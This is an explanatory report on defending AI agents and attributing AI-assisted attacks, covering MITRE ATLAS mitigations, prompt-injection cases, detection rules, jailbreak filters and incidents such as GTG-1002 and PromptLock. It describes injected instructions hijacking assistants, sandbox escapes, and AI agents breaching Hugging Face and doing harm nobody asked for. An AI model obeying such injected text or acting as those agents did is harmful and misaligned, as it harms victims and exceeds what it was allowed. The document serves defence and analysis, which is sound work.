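| Generative AI Guardrails | Screening what goes into and comes out of the model | 6 |
| Restrict AI Agent Tool Invocation on Untrusted Data | Limiting tool use once the agent has read outside content | 5 |
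| AI Agent Tool Permissions Configuration | Limiting what each tool may do | 4 |
| Privileged AI Agent Permissions Configuration | Controlling agents that have more access than an ordinary user | 4 |
| Single-User AI Agent Permissions Configuration | Controlling agents that act for one person | 4 |
| Human In-the-Loop for AI Agent Actions | Having a person approve actions | 3 |
| Memory Hardening; AI Telemetry Logging; Segmentation of AI Agent Components; Control Access to AI Models and Data at Rest | Protecting memory, keeping records, separating parts of the agent, and protecting stored models and data | 1 each |

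The three counts of four are correct only if the mitigations MITRE lists beside the two credential techniques apply to both techniques. If they apply to only one, each count falls to three.

Guardrails cover six techniques, more than any other mitigation, but that does not make them the most effective. The count depends partly on how finely MITRE's catalogue divides attacks. MITRE describes the weakness in the same way for three of the six: outside content injects instructions that the agent carries out. If MITRE had treated those three as one technique, guardrails would cover four.

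The count also doesn't reflect how often a mitigation works. A guardrail would count as covering six techniques even if it stopped 90% of injected instructions. An attacker who tried 20 different wordings would then have an 88% chance of getting at least one through, if the attempts were independent.

A company that used the table as a checklist could make the serious mistake of leaving out the restriction on tool use after an agent reads untrusted data. Four other mitigations (guardrails, tool permissions, human approval and access controls on stored models) are enough to cover all 11 techniques, and guardrails alone cover the five that the restriction covers. But the restriction works even when a guardrail fails, because it prevents an agent that has accepted an attacker's instructions from using its tools to carry them out.

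Some of the matches also look weak. MITRE's only mitigation for OpenClaw's reliance on an unchecked outside model is to control access to stored models and data. That would stop an intruder from altering a model, but it would not reveal a problem the model already had when the user chose it.

The table includes no immediate actions, even obvious ones. For example, the owners of the exposed control interfaces most urgently needed to take them offline, but that is not among the ten mitigations.

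### Publishing an incomplete answer

MITRE marked the other three techniques "Still Under Investigation" in the mitigation column. They are User Execution: Malicious Link, Escape to Host and Modify AI Agent Configuration.

These three techniques closely match the steps of the 1 February attack. The user clicked a malicious link, which let the attacker change OpenClaw's configuration, escape the sandbox and run commands on the user's computer. The table therefore offers little help against that attack, although it covers most of the techniques.

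Publishing the table with these gaps was still better than waiting. Defenders could use the 11 completed entries immediately, and the label showed that MITRE had not yet found a mitigation. Readers could have taken an empty cell to mean that no mitigation exists or that none is needed.

The label would have been more useful with a date for the next update and some provisional advice. The link attack exploited a flaw with a CVE number, so MITRE could have told users to check whether their version was affected. MITRE could also have pointed to the mitigations in ATT&CK's entry for Escape to Host while it worked on the ATLAS version.

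### Finding the chokepoints

A chokepoint is a step that every route from the attacker's entry to the harm must pass through. Blocking it stops all those routes, including ones nobody has tried yet. In workshop slides from 2024, MITRE Engenuity, a foundation set up by MITRE, advised defenders to focus on chokepoints and the start of an attack instead of trying to defend against every technique.

Prompt injection was common in the OpenClaw cases, but it is not a chokepoint, because the link attack seems not to have needed it. The attacker's web page connected to OpenClaw's gateway and changed its settings directly, so a guardrail that screens the model's input would probably have had nothing to block.

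Running commands on the machine is a better candidate for a chokepoint, because all four cases led to it. Limiting which commands the agent can run would have reduced the damage in each. But some harm does not require running commands. The researcher who found the exposed interfaces could read stored credentials from a configuration file. To protect the credentials, the owners would have had to store them elsewhere or close the interface.

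#### Attack Flow

Analysts can find chokepoints more easily if they record how the steps of an attack depend on one another. Attack Flow, the file format that analysts used for the HiddenLayer case study, records these dependencies by linking actions, conditions and operators such as AND and OR. On 30 July, Cunningham and Robbins announced a fourth version that supports ATLAS as well as ATT&CK (*Attack Flow*, 2026).

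A flow for the travel agency would start with the booking enquiry and end with the outsider logging in to the supplier's website. Between these actions it would show three conditions:

- the assistant could open the spreadsheet that contained the password;
- it could send a reply without anyone's approval;
- the supplier's website accepted a password with no second check.

The agency could have stopped the attack by removing either of the first two conditions, and the supplier could have stopped it by removing the third. None of these conditions appears in a plain list of techniques. If the assistant could also have found the password in an old email, the flow would show two routes joined by OR, and moving the spreadsheet would block only one. Both routes would still depend on the unapproved reply.

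The new version can attach mitigations and detection methods to each step, using ATT&CK's existing links. Analysts can also tag steps to show whether anyone detected them and whether a repair is complete. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense suggests using flows after an incident to see which defences failed and which worked.

Version 4 can also use AI to draft a flow from a report and suggest techniques that often occur with those already in it. This saves time, but a suggested technique is only a hypothesis about the incident. The model behind the suggestions was trained on earlier threat reports and detection data, so it may suggest techniques from familiar attacks that weren't used in a new one. Cunningham and Robbins expect analysts to check the draft against the source material. Analysts who publish quickly should also keep unconfirmed suggestions visibly separate from findings so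 that readers don't confuse the two.

### Elastic's rules for the Hugging Face intrusion

A detection rule is a search that runs over logs and raises an alert when it finds a match. After Hugging Face published its technical timeline in July 2026, Elastic matched the stages of the intrusion to rules that its customers could already switch on. Of the 11 techniques and sub-techniques Elastic lists, eight come from ATT&CK and three from ATLAS. Although AI agents carried out the attack, most of what they did on Hugging Face's servers was familiar to network defenders.

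Elastic recommends watching for four outcomes:

- a program that processes data or serves web pages starts a command line or a download tool;
- a program collects passwords or keys;
- someone uses those credentials in an unusual way;
- a new program, or one connected to an AI tool, contacts an unusual address.

Mitigations and detections stay useful longer than indicators of compromise. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, kept moving their command-and-control traffic between ordinary public services. Elastic lists 22 rules for detecting misuse of Amazon's cloud and of Kubernetes, the software that manages Hugging Face's server clusters.

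Elastic was describing its own product, and some of the features it recommends require a recent version or a language model Elastic supplies. It says it does not claim complete coverage. It tested its alert-grouping tool by replaying the intrusion with mock data based on public reports, which is a weaker test than running the rules on Hugging Face's own logs.

Elastic's rules for initial access may miss the first step of the break-in. They detect when a worker, the program that processes uploaded datasets, starts another program that it normally would not. But the agents got their first credentials by using the file-disclosure flaw to make the worker itself read them, so the worker may not have started another program. Elastic's separate rules for credential access might have raised an alert, but only a test could establish that.

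### Covered techniques that go undetected

Security teams often show their defences on the ATT&CK matrix, colouring each technique green if it has a detection rule. *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) explains that this can be misleading because a rule may detect only one way of carrying out a technique. For example, an attacker can create a scheduled task on a Windows computer by using PowerShell, by editing the registry or in several other ways.

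Feffer, who leads detection engineering at MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, proposes three measures:

- Implementation coverage is the share of the known ways to carry out a technique that the rules can detect. Rules that detect two of eight have a coverage of 2/8.
- Robustness is how hard it is for an attacker to avoid detection. A rule that looks for a file name has low robustness, because attackers can rename the file.
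- Precision is how well the rule separates attacks from normal activity.

Robustness and precision often conflict. A specific file name may be a reliable sign of an attack, but attackers can easily change it. They may have to create a scheduled task, but legitimate software also creates scheduled tasks.

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense has built a calculator that applies these measures to rules written in Sigma, a common format for detection rules. In September 2026 it tried the method on 144 Sigma rules for Windows. In a second study, it looked at the behaviour of Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government links to China, and reported that high coverage of techniques can hide gaps in all three measures.

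Implementation coverage also has a weakness, because it gives every method equal weight. Rules with 2/8 coverage would miss three quarters of attacks if attackers used all eight methods equally often, but very few if nearly all attackers used the two methods that the rules detect. The score also depends on the list of known methods, so it can fall when researchers discover a ninth.

The calculator's data on log fields covers Windows events, not the prompts and tool calls of AI agents, but measuring implementation coverage would also be useful for prompt injection. A company that screens incoming email may consider the technique covered, even though its agent also reads web pages, shared documents and third-party skills. Because the company screens only one of these four sources, its implementation coverage would be 1/4.

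Some detection rules do not work at all. The security firm Conifers examined 14,652 detections among its customers and judged that 47% of those in the average organisation needed attention, according to Help Net Security's *Threat detection dashboards are masking security coverage gaps* (2026). Some contained conditions that could never be true, searched the wrong table, or relied on logs that had stopped arriving. All still appeared as deployed on the customers' dashboards. Conifers sells software to fix such problems, and its customers may not be typical, but a team can check its own rules for the same faults.

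A published link between a technique and a rule can make a company stop looking for gaps, and AI could make this happen faster. In January 2026 Microsoft published a workflow in which a language model extracts techniques from a threat report, matches them to ATT&CK, compares them with a company's existing rules, and marks each one as covered or as a gap. The workflow is meant to speed up work that used to take days or weeks, according to @IT's *「セキュリティ専門家と同等の結果」 Microsoftが公開したAI支援の脅威分析ワークフローの中身* (2026). Microsoft claims that the extraction was about as good as an expert's, but it treats the results as a first hypothesis. An existing rule may depend on logs that the company does not collect everywhere, so someone has to test it on real data.

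### Updating a model's filters

Filters can block an attack before the model acts on it. In *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks*, Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe how Cisco updates the filters it runs for customers. They assume that no known method can stop every new attack, so a defender has to keep finding attacks and adapting to them.

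#### From intelligence to release

Every night, Cisco's system collects new research papers, security blogs and vulnerability reports from the previous 24 hours. It gives each threat a priority score between 0 and 5:

P = (T + 0.5M + S + 0.5E) / 3

T is the priority of the attack technique, M the priority of the affected models, S the credibility of the source, and E how easy the attack is to implement. An attack with T = 5, M = 4, S = 2 and E = 5 would score 3.8. If a more credible source (S = 5) had reported it, the score would be 4.8.

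Swanda and colleagues call the technique the primary factor, but the formula gives the source's credibility the same weight. They rate papers without peer review as less credible, and new attacks on language models often appear first in such papers. A threshold of 4 would send the attack in the example to an analyst only if it came from the more credible source. Analysts can add reports by hand, which should catch some attacks that score too low.

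For a threat above the threshold, a language model drafts a report and an analyst corrects it. Cisco then develops two defences in parallel. The quicker one is a YARA rule, a text pattern in a format that security teams originally used to identify malware. A person writes the rule, and Cisco tests it against a collection of prompts to check that it does not block legitimate ones. YARA rules suit attacks that reuse a template, but an attacker can often evade them by rephrasing.

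The slower defence is a machine-learning model that recognises attacks by their meaning. To train it, Cisco applies the new technique to many different harmful requests, which produces examples without waiting for real attacks. People check samples of the automatic labels.

The new filter first runs in "shadow" mode, where it processes the same traffic as the current filter but blocks nothing. Cisco keeps earlier versions unchanged so it can switch back if the new one causes trouble. Analysts then review what the filter caught and missed, and use the results in the next update.

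#### Do the filters generalise?

In *Rapid Response: Mitigating LLM Jailbreaks with a Few Examples* (2024), Peng, Michael and colleagues had already tested training a filter on variations of a few known attacks. The attacks were jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. They used a language model to generate many variations of each example, then compared five ways of adapting a defence to them. The best was a classifier that screened inputs. With one example of each jailbreak strategy, it reduced the success rate by a factor of more than 240 on jailbreaks like the examples and more than 15 on a set that differed from them.

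The gap between the two results matters because real attackers change their methods. If half of all attempts succeeded without the filter, a 15-fold reduction would lower the success rate to about 3.3%. Someone who made 100 independent attempts would still have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. With a 240-fold reduction, that chance would be about 19%.

A year later, Swanda and colleagues cited research showing that detection models often misclassify attacks unlike those in their training data. They therefore treated a filter as a way to block an attack before it becomes widespread, which gives the operator time to change what the agent can do.

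### False alarms and broken workflows

A filter or rule that stops attacks can still cause more trouble than it prevents. Attacks are rare compared with ordinary use, so even a low error rate produces many false alarms. Suppose a service receives a million prompts a day, of which 100 are attacks. A filter that catches 95% of the attacks and wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate prompts would block 95 attacks and about 1,000 legitimate prompts, so more than 90% of the prompts it blocked would be harmless.

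It takes a large test to show that false alarms are rare. If Cisco ran a new rule on 1,000 legitimate prompts and saw no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%. To show that the rate is below 0.01%, Cisco would need about 30,000 prompts with no false alarms. The test prompts would also have to resemble customers' real traffic, which may include attack material sent for legitimate reasons. Filters blocked Hugging Face's investigators when they sent such material to commercial models.

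Detection rules face a similar problem with actions that look the same whether an attacker or an administrator performs them, such as looking up a computer's network settings. *Ambiguous Techniques* (Feffer, Cunningham and Sundar, 2025) calls these actions ambiguous techniques. AI agents probably make the problem worse, because they routinely read files and run commands. To tell an attack from normal work, analysts need context, such as what the agent read just before it acted. In later work, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) scores log sources partly on how much of this context they provide.

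Elastic advises customers to quieten noisy rules only for the programs that cause the noise, and to keep alerts on stolen credentials and unusual connections even for approved AI tools. But Conifers points out that customers often cannot edit rules built into a vendor's product, so they have to either put up with the noise or switch the rule off and miss whatever it would have detected.

Catalogue mitigations can also interfere with legitimate work. If the travel agency stopped its assistant from sending mail after reading anything from outside, the assistant could no longer answer booking enquiries, which all come from outside. The agency could have a person approve each reply instead. At 30 seconds each, approving 200 replies a day would take an hour and 40 minutes, and the person might soon stop reading them carefully. It would take less staff time to let the assistant answer freely but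 give it no access to the folder with the passwords. MITRE could not have known which of these options suited a particular business, so each company has to choose for itself.

### Testing defences by emulation

Defenders can test whether a mitigation or rule works by emulating the attack, which means safely carrying out its steps on their own systems. Cunningham and Dotter report that the Secure AI project has written guidance and playbooks for emulating attacks on AI systems. The initial scenarios include prompt injection against a company's chatbot. Testers can choose which model the supporting code uses, so a company can repeat the test when it changes models. The project also planned to add the scenarios to Caldera, MITRE's tool for automating these tests.

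For the travel agency, a tester could put a fake password in the shared folder and send the assistant an enquiry with hidden instructions. The tester should record whether the assistant followed the instructions, whether the fake password left the company and whether anyone received an alert. For example, if the assistant follows the instructions but cannot open the folder, the filter has failed but the permissions have worked.

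One run of each wording is not enough, just as a single replay cannot show that a repair has worked. At 59 runs per wording, testing five wordings would take 295 runs, which is practical only if automated. An assistant that refuses every message would pass all 295, so the agency should also send ordinary booking enquiries through the same system.

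## How sure one can be about who was responsible

The travel agency can test its assistant without knowing who sent the malicious booking enquiry. But to report the sender to the police or guess the sender's next target, it needs an attribution, which is a judgement about which model, operator, organisation or state was responsible. In an AI incident, this judgement combines the answers to five questions, and an analyst may be certain of one answer and have no idea about another.

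| Question | Evidence | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the attacker use AI? | The speed of the attack, files that agents leave behind, calls to AI services, odd mistakes | The victim has some, the model's provider has more |
| Which model? | Account records, or a model's name in the attacker's code | The provider, or anyone with a copy of the code |
| Who ran it? | Account details, payments, network addresses, aliases | The provider, hosting companies and the police |
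| Did a person intend the result? | The instructions to the agent, and what the operator did when it went further | The provider and the operator |
| Was a state or company behind it? | Overlap with earlier attacks, the choice of targets, secret intelligence | Governments and large security firms |

The provider, the company that runs the model as an online service, appears in four of the five rows, so outsiders often have to trust its account.

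### What the evidence can show

Victims can seldom prove that an attacker used AI. In October 2025 the security firm Volexity said it was highly confident that UTA0388, a hacking group with suspected links to China, used language models. It based this judgment on the combination of the attackers' nonsensical decisions and the pace and variety of their attacks. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes Volexity's warning that no single piece of evidence was conclusive.

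Identifying the model is even harder. Hugging Face could tell that agents had attacked it, but learned which models the agents used only when OpenAI recognised its own models. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on a private computer leaves no records with any provider.

Even a provider may identify the wrong person, because the account holder can be another victim. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole companies' keys to AI services and used one of them for about three weeks, partly to attack other organisations. An investigator who looked only at the account would have suspected the company whose key was stolen. Attackers also make mistakes that help investigators. One French-speaking operator in the same report exposed the address of a server and several access tokens for messaging bots.

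Skill used to be another clue, since few groups without a state's resources could attack many organisations at once. Anthropic says investigators can no longer rely on this clue. A politically motivated hacker, several criminals and a state espionage operator each ran campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. Analysts who still assume that only a state could have carried out such an attack will blame states too often.

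The operator's instructions are the best evidence of intent, but they can mislead. In the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, the operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defences. Real testers might write the same thing, so a provider has to ask the supposed client. An agent can also do harm that nobody asked for, as OpenAI's agents did. Whether the operator took reasonable precautions is then a separate question.

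### How analysts state doubt

US intelligence agencies have a common standard for expressing uncertainty. Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards*, ties each probability term to a numerical range. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, issued the current version in 2015.

| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
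| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

A confidence level describes how good the basis for a judgement is, rather than how likely the judgement is to be true. It depends on the amount and quality of the evidence, the reasoning, and how well the analyst understands the subject. Someone who has tossed a coin 10,000 times can have high confidence that the chance of heads is about 50%. An analyst with one anonymous tip may think a certain group is very likely responsible, but should have low confidence in that estimate.

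ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers may confuse the two. It also tells analysts to separate evidence from assumptions, consider other explanations, say what would change their minds, and explain any change from an earlier judgement.

The directive doesn't define the confidence levels. The National Intelligence University points out that agencies have therefore used them inconsistently. Private companies don't have to follow the directive, so two vendors that both report "high confidence" may have applied different standards.

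#### Grading the source and the information

The Admiralty scale, which began in British naval intelligence and is now common in NATO countries, rates the reliability of a source separately from the credibility of its information. A letter from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable) rates the source's record, with F used when the analyst cannot judge it. A number from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable) rates the information, with 6 used when the analyst cannot judge its truth.

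The ransomware case Unit 42 investigated in 2026 shows why two grades are useful. During the ransom negotiations, the attacker told Unit 42 they had used frontier models and agent software built for attacks. An extortionist with no known record of honesty would get an F. This one also had a reason to exaggerate, since a victim may pay sooner if it fears an attacker who can work at machine speed.

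But the statement itself merits a better grade than its source. Besides the text files that the agents left behind, Unit 42 saw simultaneous calls to several AI agents. It also judged with high confidence that AI had written the attacker's custom scripts, based on elements of their user interface. With that support, the statement could reasonably get a 2 (probably true). The combined grade of F2 would show both the weak source and the good support, whereas a single grade would hide one of them.

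The information falls just short of a rating of 1 because the supporting traces come from the attacker's own activity. An attacker could plant text files that look like the work of agents, although it would be hard to fake calls to a model without making them. The attacker also used stolen keys to run models on the victim's cloud account, and the cloud company's logs might provide independent confirmation.

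Unit 42 states high confidence only about the scripts. It gives no confidence level for the broader claim that agents carried out most of the attack, and it names neither the models nor the attacker. There is little doubt about intent, because a person set the objectives, made the important decisions and demanded the ransom. The agents also left an 80-page audit of the victim's weaknesses because the attacker told them to.

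### PromptLock: ransomware from a university

On 27 August 2025, the Slovak security firm ESET (2025) announced that it had discovered PromptLock, which it called "the first AI-powered ransomware". PromptLock contained written instructions for a language model, which generated the malicious scripts on the infected computer. ESET said this could be a turning point in how cybercriminals operate. It considered PromptLock a proof of concept, but called the threat "very real".

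ESET reported in *First known AI-powered ransomware uncovered* (2025) that nobody had seen PromptLock in an actual attack and that it might be a proof of concept or unfinished work. Its researchers had found Windows and Linux versions on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for many antivirus products to scan. ESET listed the fingerprints of seven samples.

ESET could answer the first two attribution questions from the code, which called gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. According to CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’*, all ESET knew about the code's origin was that someone in the United States had uploaded it. The one clue to the author's intent was a Bitcoin address in the instructions. It was reportedly linked to Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous creator, so a victim who paid would probably not have paid the attacker.

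#### The authors come forward

Researchers at New York University wrote the malware. *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype with the same design, also written in Go and also generating scripts in Lua. Both use the SPECK cipher with a 128-bit setting. The NYU team chose SPECK because small language models can easily write the code for it, so this match is stronger evidence of a shared origin than the use of a popular programming language.

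Md Raz told CyberScoop that his team had uploaded the prototype to VirusTotal during final testing and that ESET had found it without knowing where it came from. iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* also attributes the confusion to the upload. Raz and colleagues state in their paper that they released no usable ransomware samples. This is hard to reconcile with an upload that gave an outside company working details and seven fingerprints. Telling ESET and other antivirus firms before the upload would have avoided the confusion.

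ESET added an update to the top of its blog post on 3 September but kept the original headline. The update said that the study's researchers had contacted ESET and that their prototype "closely resembles" the samples. ESET took this as support for its view that PromptLock was a proof of concept, and maintained that the samples were the first known case of AI-powered ransomware.

NYU and ESET give different impressions of the timing. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* says that ESET learned the truth two days after its announcement, but the update came a week after the press release. ESET may have known for several days before correcting the post. The claim was public before the update, because OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), an AI incident monitor entry dated 2 September, credits NYU.

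#### Whether ESET was wrong

ESET's main judgement about the code was correct, and it never claimed that criminals were behind PromptLock. The problem was mostly emphasis. "First AI-powered ransomware" was in the headline and "proof of concept" was further down, so readers could easily think an attack had happened. Raz told CyberScoop that the coverage spread so widely because PromptLock "was presented as in the wild". A headline such as "Ransomware prototype of unknown origin uses AI" would have needed no correction.

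Whether PromptLock can still be called the "first" depends on whether a laboratory prototype counts as ransomware. ESET thinks it does. NYU Tandon says PromptLock was not actual malware, and the OECD monitor lists it as a hazard because it could lead to harm but had not caused any.

The paper also gives a reason to doubt how dangerous the version ESET found would have been. Raz and colleagues tested the encryption code that two models wrote. The larger model always got the encryption right, but gpt-oss-20b, the model in ESET's samples, did so in only one of the eight runs in which its code worked at all. Most of the errors were small, and an attacker could have adjusted the decryption program to allow for them. In rare cases, the errors might have weakened the encryption or made the files impossible for anyone to recover.

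### GTG-1002: a state named without public evidence

On 13 November 2025, Anthropic announced that it had disrupted a spying campaign in which attackers used Claude Code against roughly thirty organisations and breached a small number of them. It had detected the activity in mid-September and spent ten days mapping it, banning accounts as it found them and notifying affected organisations and the authorities. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) assesses "with high confidence" that the attacker was a Chinese state-sponsored group.

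In the full report of the same name, Anthropic drops the qualification and says that a Chinese state-sponsored group conducted the operation. It gives no confidence level and no evidence for the link to China. Most of the analysis is about how Claude carried out the attacks, which Anthropic could see in its own records.

Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, gave some of the missing reasons in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and its targets matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to do nothing on a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was other evidence he could not disclose. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman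 responded that China does not support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*.

#### Weighing the clues

The group's working hours are weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose an analyst starts with a 20% estimate that the group is Chinese, and that the office hours, free weekends and quiet holiday are each three times as likely if it is. If the three clues were independent, they would raise the estimate to 87%. But all three could arise because the operators follow a Chinese office calendar. Counted as one clue, they raise the estimate only to 43%. An imitator could copy the whole calendar, and employees of a private Chinese company would follow it too, so it is weak evidence of state involvement.

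If the overlap with earlier attacks is strong, it is much better evidence, because another group's servers and habits are harder to imitate. Outsiders can't judge how strong it is, because Anthropic did not name the group or say which servers overlapped.

Some experts found the choice of model odd. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group would have private models and could expect an American company to notice the attack. She suggested that the group wanted to be seen, perhaps to send a message to Washington. That would change the motive but not the attribution. The choice of model is also weak evidence against a state's involvement, because Anthropic has since described a Russian espionage operation, GTG-20006, that used Claude throughout. In that case, other organisations' findings support the attribution. Anthropic says its attribution is consistent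 with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a known Russian hacking group, and Microsoft had published a report on one of the group's methods in July 2026.

#### How much Claude did, and a correction

Anthropic has strong evidence that the attackers used its model, but its figures on how much the model did are harder to interpret. It says Claude performed 80–90% of the campaign's tactical work. In one example from the full report, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work. The human share of the time was therefore between 1% and 14%, so Anthropic must have measured the work in some other way or averaged it over different tasks. The 80–90% figure also seems to leave out building the software that directed Claude, which Klein said was the hardest part and was done by people.

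On 14 November, a day after publishing its post, Anthropic corrected the AI's request rate from "thousands of requests per second" to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". The original rate was at least hundreds of times too high. Anthropic listed the correction, with both wordings, at the end of the post.

The error matters because Anthropic used the pace as evidence of autonomy. Several requests a second is still too fast for a person to type each one, so the process was automated, but an ordinary program can send requests at that rate. Only the content of the requests could show who made the decisions, and Anthropic did not publish any of it.

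#### The missing indicators

Critics mainly objected that the report gave defenders nothing to search for. CyberScoop reports that security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that it contained no indicators of compromise and that existing detections already covered the techniques it described. The Stack quotes another specialist, known as djnn, who would have expected domain names, file fingerprints and a mapping to ATT&CK. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* makes the same point about indicators.

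Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but asked for prompts, code samples and failures, because without them nobody could tell which tasks AI had accelerated.

Klein replied that Anthropic had given indicators to technology firms, research laboratories and others with which it had information-sharing agreements, but did not want to make them public. This answers the complaint only for large companies with such agreements. Withholding the indicators also prevents a public check of the attribution, in which other security firms could have compared the attackers' servers with those of groups they already knew. Volexity had published indicators with its report on UTA0388 a month earlier, so attributing an attack to a China-linked group doesn't necessarily require keeping them secret.

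Anthropic's practice has since changed. Guru and colleagues counted the ATT&CK techniques that GTG-1002 used, and the September 2026 report has a section of indicators for the Russian operation. That report also attributes the November 2025 campaign to a "suspected" state-sponsored group. Anthropic does not say whether its confidence has fallen or the writer chose a more careful word, though Directive 203 would have required an agency to explain which.

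#### Rewriting the claim

The full report's summary calls the campaign an operation "conducted by a Chinese state-sponsored group". A version that follows Directive 203 might read:

> The group behind these accounts was very likely working for the Chinese state. We have high confidence in this judgement because the group's infrastructure and methods overlap with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups, and we have further evidence that we cannot publish. The group's working hours also fit, but we give them little weight because they would be easy to imitate. A private contractor acting on its own could have left some of the same traces. We would reconsider if the same servers appeared in ordinary criminal attacks.

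The high confidence is Anthropic's own assessment. "Very likely" is only an example, since Anthropic has not published a probability. The new version is five sentences long instead of a few words, but readers can learn from it which evidence to ask about and what would show that the judgement was wrong.

### Which advice depends on the answer

Most urgent defensive advice does not depend on attribution. An attacker's nationality does not affect whether a patch closes a flaw or a new password locks out someone who has the old one. Other actions require answers to one or two of the five questions, but rarely to all of them.

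| Action | What someone has to know first |
|---|---|
| Patch the flaw, replace credentials, restrict an agent's tools | How the attacker got in and what they could reach |
| Ask someone to stop the attack | Which provider or hosting company the attacker is using |
| Send a legal notice or claim damages | Who ran the agent, and for which organisation |
| Warn the likely next targets | What the attacker wants |
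| Impose sanctions | Which people, company or state was responsible |

Unit 42's advice after the ransomware attack belongs almost entirely in the first row. Unit 42 tells companies to revoke credentials, end login sessions, freeze the systems that build and release software, and isolate cloud accounts, all at the same time. During the attack, the agents tried to hide backdoors in the files that configure the victim's cloud, but failed because the company did not allow changes to those files without the required checks. The same rule would have stopped a human intruder or a careless employee.

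Raz and colleagues suggest equally general defences against their own prototype: watching who opens sensitive files, planting decoy files, and limiting which AI services a computer can contact. But attribution did make one task less urgent, because companies had little reason to search their networks for the seven fingerprints once ESET knew that the samples matched a university prototype.

#### How much certainty an action needs

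Actions also differ in how much harm they do if the judgement behind them is wrong. If an action brings benefit B when the judgement is right and does harm H when it is wrong, acting is worthwhile when the probability of being right is higher than H / (B + H).

For the travel agency, an unnecessary password change might waste an hour, while a necessary one might save 99 hours of trouble. The agency should therefore change the password if there is more than a 1% chance that someone stole it. But if falsely accusing a competitor would do nine times as much harm as a correct accusation would do good, the agency would need to be more than 90% sure before making one. An analyst can therefore recommend a new password at once without yet naming a culprit.

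#### Stopping the attacker

To stop an ongoing attack, a victim needs to know who can cut off the attacker's access, but not who the attacker is. Anthropic could ban the GTG-1002 accounts as soon as it linked them to the campaign, whether or not a state was behind them. When the attacker is using a stolen key, the provider can cancel the key and should treat its owner as a victim. While Hugging Face did not know whose model the agents were using, it had no provider to ask and had to shut the agents out itself. If the attacker runs an open-weight model, no AI company can switch it off, but a hosting company may be able to disconnect the server.

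#### Law and sanctions

Legal action needs stronger evidence about the people involved. A company that sends a formal demand to the wrong firm may have to withdraw it publicly. Intent also matters, because many computer crime laws apply only to someone who meant to gain access without permission. A victim might still have a civil claim against a company whose AI agent did the damage by accident.

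Ransomware victims need to know who attacked them sooner than most victims do, because under US sanctions rules a company can be liable for paying a sanctioned group even if it did not know whom it was paying. Lawyers therefore try to identify an extortionist before a client pays. AI has removed one possible clue, the group's apparent size, because a small gang can now work like a large one.

#### Predicting the next targets

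Knowing that a state is behind an attack can help analysts predict its next victims, but past targets are often a better guide. The GTG-20006 operators targeted more than 20 organisations and showed a clear interest in Ukraine's government and in companies that make parts for military drones. They also broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi to reach particular guests. A drone manufacturer or a hotel can act on that pattern even if it doubts that the operators are Russian.

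The prediction is less reliable when it rests mainly on the attribution. If GTG-1002 works for the Ministry of State Security, organisations that interest Chinese intelligence should be worried even if they do not resemble its known victims. If it is a private contractor that sells what it steals, the next targets could be any companies with data that someone will buy. A warning to organisations of interest to Chinese intelligence should therefore mention that it depends on the attribution, so that they can reconsider the warning if Anthropic changes its mind.

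## When to publish, how much, and how to correct it

Analysts who publish a warning too early may give wrong advice. Waiting makes the warning more reliable, but it can then help fewer people, because other organisations go on running the same vulnerable system in the meantime. Analysts also have to decide how much detail to include, because an exact description of an attack can help someone repeat it.

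Wrong advice wastes readers' effort and can also give them false confidence. Suppose the travel agency tells other firms that the hidden instructions were in a booking enquiry, when they were in a supplier's brochure. Firms that start screening enquiries may think they have solved the problem and let their assistants keep reading brochures.

Something similar happened on 22 July 2026, the day after OpenAI acknowledged its part in the Hugging Face intrusion. In *AI Hacked Hugging Face Twice in One Week*, a post on the security vendor NeuralTrust's blog, Howroyd (2026) told security managers that an unknown attacker had breached Hugging Face and that OpenAI's models had broken in separately a few days later. Hugging Face and OpenAI had described the same intrusion, so anyone who relied on the post would have kept looking for a second attacker who did not exist.

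Technical detail can help attackers most when a flaw is easy to exploit. According to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026), which governs how EU authorities share reports of exploited flaws, a report may occasionally be enough for someone with limited skills to build an attack. It gives the example of software whose vulnerable version differs only slightly from a safe one, so that comparing the two reveals the flaw.

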